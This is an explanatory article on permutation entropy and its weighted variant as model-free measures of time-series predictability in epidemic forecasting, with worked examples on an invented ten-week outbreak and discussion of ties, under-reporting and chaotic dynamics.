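# Permutation entropy as a measure of how predictable a time series is, and its use in epidemic forecasting

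## What is permutation entropy, and what is it meant to tell a forecaster?

Permutation entropy measures how varied the ups and downs in a time series are. A time series is a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as an hourly temperature or a weekly count of flu patients. The calculation takes a few consecutive values at a time, keeps only their order (which is lowest, which comes next, which is highest) and counts how often each order turns up. Permutation entropy is low when the same few orders keep recurring and high when all possible orders are about equally common.

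Bandt and Pompe (2002), in *Permutation Entropy*, proposed the measure as a way to describe the complexity of noisy data. Riedl, Müller and Wessel (2013), in *Practical considerations of permutation entropy*, listed applications to brain recordings, heartbeats, lasers and stock indices. The measure's use in forecasting developed separately. Low entropy means that a series in some sense keeps repeating itself, which ought to make it easier to forecast, so several groups began to treat one minus the entropy as a score for predictability. Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, brought that score to epidemics. The score can be computed without building a forecasting model. Few studies have checked whether outbreaks with low entropy do get better forecasts.

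### The epidemic curve and its forecast

The time series of an outbreak is the epidemic curve, a plot of new cases, hospital admissions or deaths per day or week. *How Are Public Health Data Visualized*, a teaching script from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes it as a histogram with time along the bottom and new cases up the side. Each bar can cover an hour, as after a contaminated meal at a wedding, or a week, as in a long flu season. One curve in CDC's *How to Read an Epi Curve* shows a *Salmonella* outbreak that investigators traced to red onions. It starts on June 19, 2020, peaks on July 11 and covers 1,127 illnesses. The latest bars of such a curve are always provisional because officials need several weeks to identify an illness and link it to the outbreak, so a curve that seems to be falling may only be incomplete.

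A forecast estimates future values, and the forecast horizon is how far ahead it reaches. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes CDC's flu-forecasting exercise, in which teams estimated weekly hospital admissions in every US state one to four weeks ahead. For each week, they supplied a single best guess and 23 quantiles, which describe a range of possible values and their probabilities. The horizon is easy to confuse with the window, which is the stretch of past observations used in a calculation. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish the two in *EpiFlow*, a system for forecasting COVID-19 admissions in Virginia.

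Forecast error is the distance between the forecast and what then happened. For single-number forecasts, it is often the average size of the miss. For forecasts made of quantiles, epidemiologists mostly use the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and true values that fall outside them. Either number means little by itself, since a miss of 50 admissions would be excellent for Texas in January and poor for Vermont in June. Forecasters therefore divide the error by that of a simple baseline forecast, so a ratio below 1 means that the model beat the baseline. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* does this for three recent US flu seasons, with the ratio taken over all places, dates and horizons together.

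An invented outbreak makes this concrete. Suppose a town reports these weekly cases over ten weeks:

3, 5, 9, 14, 20, 17, 12, 8, 6, 4

The simplest baseline forecasts that next week's cases will equal this week's. For weeks 3 to 10 it misses by 4, 5, 6, 3, 5, 4, 2 and 2 cases, or 3.9 on average. A slightly more complex trend rule assumes that the latest change will repeat, so after 3 and 5 cases it forecasts 7. It misses by 2, 1, 1, 9, 2, 1, 2 and 0, or 2.25 on average, which is 0.58 times the baseline's average error. Half of the trend rule's total error comes from week 6, when it forecasts 26 cases and the town has 17.

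### Why a bad forecast is ambiguous

Now suppose that a far more elaborate model has a ratio of 1.1, so it does worse than repeating last week's number. One explanation is that the model is poor. Many epidemic forecasts use some version of the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and computes how fast they move from each group to the next. Such a model needs a value for the basic reproductive number, R0, the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If that value is wrong, or people change how they mix during the outbreak, the forecast will be wrong too. Another explanation is that the case counts hold so little usable structure that a better model would also fail. Scarpino and Petri recall that real-time predictions for the 2003 SARS outbreak did not match the data, and they describe it as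 an open question whether such failures come from gaps in understanding and poor data or from some fundamental limit.

Ecologists who forecast animal and plant populations also need to know whether a forecast is poor because of the model or because the system is hard to predict. Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, therefore distinguish realised predictability, the accuracy a particular model reaches, from intrinsic predictability, the best accuracy any model could reach on that system. They illustrate this with a laboratory population of ciliates (single-celled organisms), which they forecast using the average of past values, ARIMA (a standard statistical method that extrapolates from a series' own recent values and changes), and a more flexible method that can follow nonlinear dynamics. The population has one intrinsic predictability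 but three realised predictabilities, which vary with how much of the past each method can exploit. ARIMA and the flexible method were about equally accurate, from which Pennekamp and colleagues infer that there was little nonlinearity for the flexible method to pick up.

Trying more models does not settle how predictable a time series is, because the best result so far is only a lower limit on the possible accuracy, and the next model might beat it. The usual checks on a fitted model don't help much either. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (Garland, James and Bradley, 2014) discusses the common practice of testing whether a model's errors look like random noise. If they do, the model has captured as much as a model of its form can, but a model of another form might still do better.

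A forecaster would like an estimate of the ceiling on forecast accuracy that does not depend on any model. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the best existing forecasts are already close to the ceiling, further work on them is a poor use of effort even when their accuracy is low, but if the gap is wide, further work is promising. Garland and colleagues similarly argue that if a method forecasts badly even though the series has plenty of structure, the method is wrong for the job and the forecaster should look for another. A model-free estimate also helps in comparing diseases. Scarpino and Petri wanted to compare measles with gonorrhoea and dengue, which spread so differently that no single mechanistic model would suit all three.

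### From a coin to a case count

Permutation entropy is a special use of Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon devised in 1948 for the theory of communication. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. Its usual unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Pennekamp and colleagues interpret the entropy in bits as the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the outcome. A fair coin takes one question, and a fair eight-sided die takes three because each question can halve the remaining faces. An ordinary six-sided die has an entropy of 2.58 bits.

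Bias lowers the entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a person who always guesses heads will rarely be surprised, and a coin with two heads has none. The formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all outcomes. An outcome of probability 1/8 contributes a surprise of 3 bits, one of probability 1/2 a surprise of 1 bit, and H is the average surprise. It is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and with k outcomes the largest value is log₂ k.

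Shannon entropy is of little use to a forecaster when calculated directly from case counts. The ten counts in the example are all different, so each has a frequency of one tenth and the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten outcomes. Shuffling the weeks leaves the entropy at 3.32 bits, although the shuffled curve no longer looks like an epidemic. As Riedl and colleagues note, the classical formula ignores the order of values in time, and forecasting depends on that order.

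Bandt and Pompe were concerned with a further difficulty. Shannon's formula needs a limited set of outcomes, like the faces of a die, which measurements don't have. The common remedy was to divide the range of values into bins. With one cut at 10 cases, the example becomes three lows, four highs and three lows. With a cut at 100, it becomes ten lows and no longer shows the epidemic, so the result depends on where the analyst puts the cut. Bandt and Pompe point out that for certain simple chaotic equations, any misplaced cut gives an entropy that is too low, and Garland and colleagues warn that careless binning can also add complexity that the system does not have. Ideal cuts exist for some mathematical systems, but finding them requires knowing the equations that generate the data, and nobody knows those for a flu season.

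Bandt and Pompe wanted to derive symbols from the data "without further model assumptions", so they compared each value with its neighbours. Whether this week had more cases than last week is clear in a village or a megacity, without choosing cut-offs for the case counts. They wrote that existing measures of complexity worked very well on simulated data but that most broke down once noise was added. In their voice recording, a faint hum from the electric mains caused a standard speech detector to register the silence before the first word as a regular signal. Permutation entropy correctly stayed high there and fell when the speaker voiced a vowel. Bandt and Pompe tested whether the measure could tell regular from irregular signals, and did no forecasting.

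### Ordinal patterns and the formula

An ordinal pattern lists the ranks of several values in time order, with 1 for the smallest. The values 9, 1, 7 have the pattern 3-1-2, because the first is the largest, the second is the smallest and the third is in between. Some papers instead list the positions of the values from smallest to largest. Pennekamp and colleagues, for instance, turn 11, 6, 8 into 2-3-1, because the second value is the smallest, the third comes next and the first is the largest. Both conventions group the same sequences together, so they give the same entropy.

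The pattern length, d, is the number of values in a pattern. Papers also call it the embedding dimension, the order or the word length. Three values can be ordered in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. On an epidemic curve, 1-2-3 is growth and 3-2-1 is decline. The middle week is highest in 1-3-2 and 2-3-1, which makes a small peak, and lowest in 2-1-3 and 3-1-2, which makes a dip. The number of patterns grows fast with d, to 24 for d = 4 and 120 for d = 5. Bandt and Pompe recommended lengths from 3 to 7, but they had thousands of observations. Adiga and colleagues, working with weekly epidemic data, stop at 4.

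The other setting is the delay, τ, the number of time steps between consecutive values in a pattern. With τ = 1, the first pattern in the example uses weeks 1, 2 and 3, while with τ = 2 it would use weeks 1, 3 and 5. Scarpino and Petri present their main results with τ = 1, and so do Adiga and colleagues.

Once d and τ are settled, the analyst slides along the series one step at a time and writes down the pattern at each step. A window of N observations gives N − (d − 1)τ overlapping patterns. The share of each pattern π among them is its frequency, p(π), and Shannon's formula does the rest:

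H = −Σ p(π) log₂ p(π)

PE = H / log₂(d!)

The division in the last line puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, because H is at most log₂(d!), its value when all d! patterns are equally common. Similarly, a six-sided die has an entropy of at most 2.58 bits. The division also makes the result the same whatever base the logarithms use. Bandt and Pompe mostly divided by d − 1 instead, and Riedl and colleagues give both versions, so readers comparing published values need to check which version each paper used. Here, permutation entropy (PE) means the 0-to-1 version, and the predictability score is 1 − PE.

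### The ten weeks worked through

For the invented outbreak, d = 3 and τ = 1 give 10 − 2 = 8 patterns.

| Weeks | Cases | Ordinal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3, 5, 9 | 1-2-3 |
| 2–4 | 5, 9, 14 | 1-2-3 |
| 3–5 | 9, 14, 20 | 1-2-3 |
| 4–6 | 14, 20, 17 | 1-3-2 |
| 5–7 | 20, 17, 12 | 3-2-1 |
| 6–8 | 17, 12, 8 | 3-2-1 |
| 7–9 | 12, 8, 6 | 3-2-1 |
| 8–10 | 8, 6, 4 | 3-2-1 |

Growth occurs three times, the peak once and decline four times, so the frequencies are 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8. The other three patterns never occur and contribute nothing. The surprises attached to the three frequencies are 1.415, 3 and 1 bits, and the average is

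H = (3/8 × 1.415) + (1/8 × 3) + (4/8 × 1) = 0.531 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.41 bits

Dividing by log₂ 6 = 2.585 gives a PE of 0.54, and the predictability score is 0.46.

The table's eight rows correspond to the trend rule's eight forecasts. Each row holds the two weeks used to make the forecast and the week being forecast. Where the pattern is 1-2-3 or 3-2-1, the forecast is never off by more than two cases. In the one row with the pattern 1-3-2, it is off by nine. This illustrates the intuition behind the approach, that a simple rule can follow long runs of the same pattern.

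Bandt and Pompe's example was the series 4, 7, 9, 10, 6, 11, 3, which has an H of 1.52 bits for d = 3. Riedl and colleagues use 6, 9, 11, 12, 8, 13, 5 in their tutorial and get the same entropy, because their series is the earlier one with 2 added to every value, which doesn't change their order.

### A steady rise, and pure noise

If the town's cases had risen every week for ten weeks, all eight patterns would be 1-2-3. A single outcome with probability 1 has no uncertainty, so H and PE would both be 0 and the predictability score would be 1. A fall every week would give the same result. The score doesn't reflect how fast cases rise. A curve that rises by one case a week and a curve that doubles every week both score 1, although a hospital manager would want to know which to expect.

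White noise, a series in which every value is an independent random draw, is at the other end. Every order is equally likely, so in a long series all six patterns appear about equally often and PE comes close to 1. A ten-week window has only eight patterns, which cannot be divided evenly among six kinds, so its PE can be at most 0.97.

Real series fall somewhere between these extremes. In the university textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026) order series from periodic through chaotic to random. A periodic series contains a small fraction of the possible patterns, and a chaotic one contains more. Some patterns may never occur in a noise-free chaotic system, however long it is observed, but a little measurement noise is enough to make them appear. Scarpino and Petri computed the entropy of weekly measles cases in Texas from 1927 to 1965,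 one year at a time, and compared it with white noise as a high-entropy reference and a slightly noisy sine wave as a low-entropy one. The measles series was about as disordered as the white noise at some times and close to the sine wave at others.

### What a score can and cannot be taken to mean

Imperfect counting also changes the score. Suppose three of the town's week 8 cases are reported late and counted in week 9. The last four counts are then 12, 5, 9, 4 instead of 12, 8, 6, 4. The outbreak and the total number of cases are the same, but two of the four declining patterns have become a dip and a peak. Five different patterns now occur instead of three, so PE rises from 0.54 to 0.83 and the predictability score drops from 0.46 to 0.17.

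Pennekamp and colleagues use the term "lost information" for structure that the system passed on from past to present but that errors in measurement or processing have destroyed. Permutation entropy does not separate lost information from the new information that the system generates at each step. The average amount of new information per step is the system's entropy rate. A low predictability score can therefore result from an erratic disease or from erratic reporting. Both make it harder to forecast from the reported counts alone, but better reporting would fix only the second. Strictly, then, the score describes the records rather than the epidemic, although intrinsic predictability was supposed to be a property of the system.

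Sources differ on how literally to take 1 − PE. Pennekamp and colleagues treat it as an approximation of intrinsic predictability, although their own analyses use a weighted variant in which large swings count for more than small ones. Xu and colleagues are more cautious. For series made of a limited set of symbols, such as the sequence of places a person visits, Fano's inequality converts entropy into a true upper limit on the share of correct predictions. 1 − PE has no such derivation, and they class it as an empirical measure. They write that its absolute value has no clear meaning and that only comparisons between values do. This more cautious reading is safer. A forecaster can use the town's 0.46 to judge whether its curve is more or less regular than another, provided that both scores come from the same d, τ and N. The score does not mean that a perfect model would be right 46% of the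 time, or that it would remove 46% of the baseline's error.

Adiga and colleagues compared the scores of two Virginia series from October 2021 to December 2023: COVID-19 hospital admissions and the amount of virus in wastewater. Wastewater scored considerably lower, which fits the many things that disturb a sewage sample, such as rainfall and collection timing. Smoothing the wastewater signal raised its score, so they used the smoothed version in their forecasting models. The comparison between the two raw signals is informative, but the gain from smoothing is harder to interpret, because averaging neighbouring weeks lengthens the runs of rises and falls in any series and would raise the score of pure noise as well.

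## Why does the size of the numbers not matter, and when does it matter after all?

An ordinal pattern depends only on how its values rank by size. A strictly increasing function always gives a larger output for a larger input, so applying one to every value in a series leaves the ranks inside each pattern unchanged. The pattern frequencies and PE therefore stay the same too.

Multiplying by ten keeps the counts in the same order, and so does taking logarithms, as long as no count is zero. Weeks 4 to 6 of the invented outbreak had 14, 20 and 17 cases. Ten times as many would be 140, 200 and 170, and the natural logarithms are 2.64, 3.00 and 2.83. All three have the pattern 1-3-2. Turning the curve upside down does not change PE either, because it swaps patterns in pairs, such as 1-2-3 with 3-2-1 and 1-3-2 with 3-1-2, without changing how evenly the series uses them. *On the Relation of KS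 Entropy and Permutation Entropy* (2014) points out that the values need not be numbers, provided that they have an order.

Because permutation entropy (PE) depends only on the order of the values, it can be compared between series of very different sizes. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* (Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lists an average of 542,456 reported chlamydia cases a year in the United States from 2006 to 2014, and 9,907 polio cases a year from 1921 to 1971. An analyst can compare the PE values of the two series directly, without the baseline that forecast errors need. If a state's population hardly changes, its admissions and its admissions per 100,000 people have nearly the same PE. Under-reporting also leaves PE unchanged if the reported share is constant. If a health department records exactly 40% of infections every week, its curve is 0.4 times the true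 one and has the same PE, even if nobody knows that the share is 40%.

The function f has to be the same for every week. Subtracting a seasonal average can change the patterns because it subtracts different amounts from different weeks. Smoothing can also change them.

### Doubling every 3 days or every 30

PE doesn't measure how high the counts are or how fast they change, so any unbroken rise has a PE of 0. Suppose two outbreaks both start at 100 cases a day, and the daily count doubles every 3 days in one and every 30 days in the other. After 30 days the first has 102,400 cases a day and the second has 200, but both have a PE of 0.

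Suppose two outbreaks start at 100 cases and grow steadily, and forecasters expect one to double every 3 days and the other every 30. The outbreaks have the same PE, but the fast one is harder to forecast. If the true doubling times are 10% longer, at 3.3 and 33 days, the slow outbreak reaches 188 cases after 30 days, 12 fewer than the forecast of 200. The fast one reaches about 54,500, so the forecast of 102,400 is nearly double the true figure.

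### When chance reorders the weeks

Dividing recorded counts by ten doesn't change their permutation entropy, because the order of the values stays the same. An epidemic a tenth of the size can have a different permutation entropy, because chance plays a larger part in small counts.

The simplest model of chance variation in weekly counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen in a week if they occur independently at some average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a count with a mean of 10,000 typically differs from that mean by about 100, or 1%, while a count with a mean of 100 typically differs by about 10, or 10%. If the mean rises by 10% from one week to the next, the recorded count is therefore more likely to rise too when the mean is 10,000 than when it is 100.

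| Mean this week | Mean next week | Count rises | Counts are equal | Count falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 110 | 74.4% | 2.2% | 23.4% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 37.6% | 29.9% | 32.5% |

The underlying growth is identical in all three rows. At 10,000 cases, the record practically always shows it. At 100 cases, nearly a quarter of the comparisons go the wrong way, which breaks up runs of 1-2-3 and raises PE. At a mean of 1 case, the record is almost useless for telling growth from decline, and 30% of the pairs are ties, which have no defined order. Real case counts usually vary more than a Poisson count because infections come in clusters, so noise will usually disrupt the order more than the table shows.

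A small town can therefore have a higher PE than a city with the same epidemic, and a single place's PE can rise when its cases become rare. Scarpino and Petri argue that fewer cases cannot by themselves explain why PE rose after measles vaccination, because PE is unaffected by magnitude. This is true when every count is multiplied by the same positive number, but not necessarily when counts become small enough for chance to reorder them.

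### Cases that nobody records

Incomplete reporting brings in the same kind of chance. A clinic doesn't report exactly 40% of infections. Each infected person may or may not see a doctor and take a test, so the recorded share wobbles from week to week even if the average share never changes. Abeliuk and colleagues modelled this by giving every case the same probability p of entering the record, independently of the others. If X is the true weekly count and Y the recorded one, then

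Var(Y) = p² Var(X) + p(1 − p) E[X]

where Var is the variance and E[X] is the average true count. The first term is the variance that exact rescaling would give. The second is extra noise from the accidents of reporting.

How much the noise matters depends on the size of the outbreak. Abeliuk and colleagues worked this out for autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values and is a common sign that the past helps to predict the future. For a series whose average and variance stay constant over time, their result rearranges to

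autocorrelation of Y ≈ autocorrelation of X ÷ (1 + (1 − p)/p × E[X]/Var(X))

If a disease averages 100 cases a week with a standard deviation of 30, and one case in ten is recorded, then (1 − p)/p is 9 and E[X]/Var(X) is 100/900. The divisor is therefore 2, and the autocorrelation halves. If the epidemic has the same shape but is a hundred times larger, with an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, the divisor is 1.01 and the autocorrelation falls by about 1%.

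There is no such formula for PE, so Abeliuk and colleagues measured the effect. They took the weekly state-level counts that Scarpino and Petri had used for eight diseases, including influenza, measles and whooping cough. For each disease, they drew 100 random one-year windows, deleted cases at random and used a weighted version of PE to compare the entropy with that of the full series. Entropy rose as they deleted more cases, with both one-year and two-year windows. The "full" series were official reports that had already missed many infections, so the experiment shows what happens when an incomplete record loses more cases, but not how far the official counts are from the real epidemics.

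They tested forecasts only on artificial series. As the recorded share shrank, the error of an ARIMA model grew until the model was hardly better than forecasting the average of past counts. In these series, the rise in entropy came with a loss of forecast accuracy.

Random deletion is the least harmful kind of incomplete recording. In practice, the share of infections recorded often changes over time, because laboratories run short of kits or a health ministry starts testing people without symptoms. Suppose infections grow by 10% a week from 1,000, and the recorded share alternates between 20% and 15%. The true counts are 1,000, 1,100, 1,210, 1,331, 1,464 and 1,611, which give a PE of 0. The recorded counts are 200, 165, 242, 200, 293 and 242. Half of their patterns are dips and half are peaks, so PE is 0.39. If infections had doubled every week, the fall in the share from 20% to 15% would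 have been too small to reverse any comparison, and PE would have stayed at 0. Changes in testing can also lower PE. If infections are steady but testing expands steadily, the recorded counts keep rising.

When records are incomplete, PE can fall even as forecasts get worse. Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, studied daily counts of malicious emails at a research institute, which received an average of 2,233 a day, and at a company, which received 184. They forecast the next day's count with ARIMA and with a neural network. When they deleted emails at random, PE and forecast error rose in both organisations. They then imitated real security filters, which block only some kinds of email. PE and forecast error again rose together at the institute. At the company, stricter filtering made forecasts worse but lowered PE,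 which would normally suggest a more predictable series.

This is only one series, and it tracks emails rather than infections. But a testing policy that picks out severe cases resembles a security filter more than random deletion. Tavabi and colleagues call the company's entropy trend unexpected and do not establish its cause. One possible cause is ties, which are more common when a strict filter leaves smaller counts. Some ways of handling ties lower PE.

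### What to do with equal values

Bandt and Pompe developed PE for measurements on a continuous scale, where two values are almost never equal. Case counts are whole numbers and often small, so ties are more likely. Traversaro, Ciarrocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing different approaches to compute Permutation Entropy with coarse time series*, distinguish ties that belong to the process, as in monthly US polio counts, from ties that an imprecise instrument creates by rounding.

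The most common rule ranks equal values by order of appearance, treating the earlier one as smaller. It is easy to program, but it assigns 5, 5, 5 the pattern 1-2-3, the same as steady growth. *Generalized Ordinal Patterns Allowing for Ties and Their Applications in Hydrology* (2024) gives a more glaring example, in which 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, 10, 100, 1000 get the same pattern. *On the Relation of KS Entropy and Permutation Entropy* acknowledges that its own rule for equal values is arbitrary, and notes that the choice hardly matters where ties are rare.

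When ties are common, the rule creates false structure. Zunino, Olivares Zamora and colleagues (2017), in *Permutation entropy based time series analysis*, applied the rule to computer-generated random numbers recorded at low resolution, and the results wrongly indicated that successive values were related.

For example, when a disease strikes purely at random and averages one case a week, about 71% of its three-week patterns contain a tie. If the analyst breaks ties by order of appearance, 1-2-3 should make up 36% of all patterns and 3-2-1 only 5%, although the disease has no tendency to grow. PE is then 0.92 instead of 1. This distortion is modest, but it becomes severe as cases get rarer. At one case every ten weeks, most patterns are 0, 0, 0, which the rule counts as growth, and PE drops to 0.35. The predictability score is then 0.65, higher than the 0.46 of the town's smooth epidemic,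 even though nobody can predict the disease's next case.

The other simple rule, which Bandt and Pompe recommended, is to add a tiny random number to each value. Tied values are then equally likely to be ranked in either order, so the PE of the random disease returns to 1. But the rule gives a misleading result for a place with no cases for a whole year. Its 52 weekly zeros get a PE close to 1, which indicates almost complete disorder, even though a forecast of zero would have been right every week. Ranking ties by order of appearance gives a PE of 0.

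Scarpino and Petri used both rules and report that the choice did not affect their results, and Xu and colleagues repeat in general terms that it has no substantive effect. This is plausible for much of the disease data. The chlamydia figures above average about 209 cases per state per week over 50 states and 52 weeks, so ties are rare. Polio averages about 4, and a seasonal disease with that average has many weeks at or near zero, where ties are more likely. A finding that pools many states and diseases may well hold under either rule even when the score of a single state with few cases changes from one end of the scale to the other. It is therefore worth trying both rules when computing PE for a rare disease.

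Researchers have proposed better remedies, each with a drawback for epidemics:

- Leaving out tied patterns is simple, but for the random disease with one case a week it would discard 71% of the data. It also discards mainly the quiet periods, so the result describes outbreaks only.
- An extended set of patterns treats "equal" as an outcome of its own. Three values then have 13 possible patterns instead of 6, so flat weeks no longer pass for growth. *Calculating permutation entropy without permutations* (2020) follows the same idea with a different encoding, which gives the ordinary PE when there are no ties. With more patterns to fill, the method needs more data.
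- Data-driven imputation, which Traversaro and colleagues favour, first counts the patterns without ties and then assigns each tied pattern to a compatible one in proportion to those counts. The values 5, 5, 8 could be 1-2-3 or 2-1-3. If 1-2-3 is four times as common among the untied patterns, it gets the tied one with probability 0.8.

Traversaro and colleagues compared these methods on simulated chaotic series of 100,000 values. They computed the true PE, cut each value to two decimals to create ties, and checked how closely each method recovered the true PE. The extended patterns consistently underestimated it. Imputation came closest, and was generally more accurate than leaving tied patterns out. The test suits instruments that round, because a true order existed before the rounding. Two successive weeks with no polio cases have no hidden order to recover. Imputation would also fill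 the quiet months with patterns taken from the busy ones, when ties are rarer. For small case counts, the extended patterns seem more faithful to the data, even though they did worse in this test.

### Weighted permutation entropy

Low counts and patchy reporting do most of their damage through small movements, which count for as much in PE as large ones. Cuesta-Frau (2019), in *Permutation entropy: Influence of amplitude information on time series classification performance*, illustrates this with the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3000 and 1, 2000, 2001, which all have the same pattern. Fadlallah, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Weighted-permutation entropy*, proposed to count each pattern in proportion to the variance of the values that form it. For the pattern that starts at time t, the weight is

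w(t) = (1/d) Σ (x − x̄)²

where the sum runs over the d values in the pattern and x̄ is their average. The weighted frequency of a pattern π is the total weight of its occurrences divided by the total weight of all patterns:

p_w(π) = (sum of w(t) over all t with pattern π) / (sum of w(t) over all t)

Weighted permutation entropy (WPE) is the Shannon entropy of these frequencies, divided by log₂(d!) as in PE. If all the weights are equal, WPE is the same as PE.

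In the town's ten weeks, the first three values, 3, 5 and 9, average 5.67 and have a weight of 6.2. The steepest part of the rise, 9, 14 and 20, has a weight of 20.2, and the last part of the decline, 8, 6 and 4, has a weight of 2.7. The weights for each pattern add up as follows.

| Ordinal pattern | Occurrences | Share in PE | Total weight | Share in WPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 3 | 37.5% | 40.0 | 50.4% |
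| 1-3-2 | 1 | 12.5% | 6.0 | 7.6% |
| 3-2-1 | 4 | 50.0% | 33.3 | 42.0% |

The outbreak's weighted permutation entropy (WPE) is 0.51, slightly below its permutation entropy (PE) of 0.54. The gap is wider in the version with late reports, where PE rises to 0.83 but WPE only to 0.71, because the false dip and peak involve few cases. Weighting also means that it no longer matters how the analyst ranks a tie such as 0, 0, 0, which has no variance and so no weight. A year with no cases at all has no WPE, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

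Garland and colleagues used WPE in their study of forecasting because some signals switch between two levels with a little noise on top. Most patterns in such a signal come from the noise, so PE is close to 1 and doesn't reflect the switching, which is the real structure. The switches contribute most to WPE. An epidemic curve that has long troughs with small fluctuations between its outbreaks is somewhat similar.

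WPE loses part of this invariance. Fadlallah and colleagues note that it stays the same only under affine transformations, that is, multiplying every value by one constant and adding another. Uniform under-reporting and converting cases to cases per 100,000 therefore still leave it unchanged, but taking logarithms does not. On the logarithms of the town's counts, PE is still 0.54, but WPE falls from 0.51 to 0.43 because the early climb from 3 to 9 weighs more on that scale than the later one from 9 to 20. Epidemiologists often work with logarithms, since exponential growth becomes a straight line, so they would have to choose a scale before comparing two WPE values.

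Giving large movements a large weight is also a risk. Fadlallah and colleagues placed a single spike in a series of random noise, and WPE fell sharply in the windows around the spike while PE barely moved. They regard this as a strength because WPE detects the abrupt change. For a forecaster, though, the drop can mislead, because nothing in the series gave warning of the spike. With d = 3, three successive patterns contain the spike, as their last, middle and first value in turn. If the spike is large enough, those three patterns share nearly all the weight equally, and WPE is log₂ 3 / log₂ 6 = 0.61 however random the other values are. A health department that publishes a month's backlog of cases on one day would produce the same effect, making its data look more predictable.

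Epidemic researchers have not settled on one version of permutation entropy (PE). Abeliuk and colleagues used weighted permutation entropy (WPE) to reduce the influence of noise. Scarpino and Petri present ordinary PE as their main result and report similar findings with a weighted version, including a predictability score that falls as the series gets longer. They say that weighting reduces the effect of rare, large fluctuations. But the variance weights of Fadlallah and colleagues reduce the influence of small fluctuations instead.

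Studies outside epidemiology give mixed results on whether WPE works better than PE. Fadlallah and colleagues found that WPE, but not PE, could distinguish brain recordings of people viewing a face from those of people viewing a striped patch. Cuesta-Frau then tested both on six collections of series, including heartbeats, household electricity use and brain recordings with and without epileptic seizures, and recorded how often each put a series in the correct one of two classes. With d = 3, PE did better on five collections and WPE on one. On the seizure recordings, PE was right 91.5% of the time and WPE 80%. Neither study tested forecasting, and the quiet stretches of a signal may be useful for classification.

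The better choice for epidemics probably depends on which errors matter. If forecasters measure error in cases or admissions, the weeks around the peak account for most of the total error, and WPE gives those weeks the most weight. For early warning, the low weeks when an outbreak begins matter most, and WPE nearly discards them. Computing both takes little extra effort. A PE far above the WPE indicates that most of the disorder is in small movements, where low counts and erratic reporting are the first things to check.

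## Why should low entropy mean that a series can be forecast?

Computing PE or WPE doesn't involve making a forecast, so treating a low value as a sign of predictability needs a justification. Garland and colleagues offer one based on a chain of equalities. With long enough patterns, permutation entropy equals the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, which measures how fast a system produces new information. That in turn equals the Shannon entropy rate, the average new information in each observation for someone who knows the past. The rest of the information in each observation is already in the past, where a forecaster can use it, so they take 1 − PE as an approximation of how much there is to use. They state one condition, that observational noise is small, but each step has others, and epidemic data meet few of them.

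### Old and new information in an observation

The uncertainty in an observation splits into two parts:

H(present) = redundancy + entropy rate

Redundancy is the information that the present observation shares with past ones. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the present observation that remains once the whole past is known.

Suppose a clinic labels every week as busy or quiet. Half of all weeks are busy, and each week has a 90% chance of having the same label as the one before. A forecaster who doesn't know last week's label has 1 bit of uncertainty about this week's, as with a fair coin toss. Knowing last week's label reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, as with a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time. The entropy rate is therefore 0.47 bits a week, and the redundancy is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the weeks were independent, the redundancy would be 0 and past labels would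 not help forecast the next one.

A low entropy rate means that some method could forecast a series well, but it doesn't identify that method, and other methods may miss the redundancy. If busy and quiet weeks strictly alternate, last week's label determines this week's, so the redundancy is the full 1 bit and the entropy rate is 0. But a forecaster who repeats last week's label will be wrong every time. Garland and colleagues make the same point about linear methods, which cannot use nonlinear redundancy.

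### How chaos produces new information

A quantity on a continuous scale has infinitely many possible values, and the entropy of its measured values grows without limit as the instrument records more decimal places. The theory of chaotic systems offers a way to define a finite entropy rate for such quantities.

A chaotic system follows fixed rules exactly, but it magnifies small differences so quickly that nobody can forecast it far ahead. The logistic map, a standard example, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.32 and 0.26 after six steps, and to 0.45 and 0.72 after eight.

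The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which such a gap grows while it is still small. Each step multiplies the gap by about e^λ. For the logistic map λ is ln 2, so gaps double on average. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, use the exponent to estimate how long a forecast stays useful:

predictability time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

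With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the logistic map is predictable for about 6.6 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only ten steps.

Dividing a system's possible states into cells and recording which cell it is in at each step produces a sequence with an entropy rate. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is the highest rate that any such division can give. For the logistic map, a single cut at 0.5 is enough to reach it. The resulting sequence of lefts and rights is as random as tosses of a fair coin, so its entropy rate is 1 bit per step, or ln 2 in natural units. This equals the Lyapunov exponent because a measurement leaves the finer digits of a state hidden, and each doubling of the gap between nearby states reveals one more binary digit.

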